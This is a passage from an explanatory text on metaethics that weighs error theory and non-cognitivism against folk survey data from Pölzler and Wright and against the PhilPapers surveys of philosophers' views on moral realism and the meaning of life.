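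Error theory is also harder to defend if many speakers are content to say that morality depends on their culture, because the theory requires moral claims to aim at a special kind of fact. An error theorist can answer, as with Maya and the bishop, that speakers are poor judges of what their words commit them to. In Pölzler and Wright's abstract truth test, 73 percent of the answers were that moral sentences are true or false, which is awkward for non-cognitivists. Blackburn, who is happy to call moral claims true, can accept this result more easily than Ayer can.

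### How philosophers answer

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest of its kind, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. As Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism. Among atheists, 59 percent were realists, so religious belief does not explain the majority. In 2009, 56 percent of a smaller group favored realism, but the 2020 survey covered a wider population, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

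Philosophers are more confident about some things people value than about others. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33 percent of respondents thought the meaning of life is subjective, 32 percent thought it is objective, and 16 percent thought there isn't one.

Most philosophers favor realism, while fewer than a quarter of the answers in Pölzler and Wright's abstract tasks did. Some of this gap may come from training, since philosophers know the arguments and are less likely to confuse "we can't know who is right" with "both are right". The surveys' questions also differed. Philosophers in the PhilPapers survey chose a label, and even a subjectivist can accept realism as Sayre-McCord defines it, so the 62 percent may include some people who are not objectivists. Pölzler and Wright's participants chose among six positions in several ways, and most of them changed their answer from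 one task to the next. Philosophers might be more consistent if they took the same tests, but their verdicts on trolley cases have also changed with the order of the cases.
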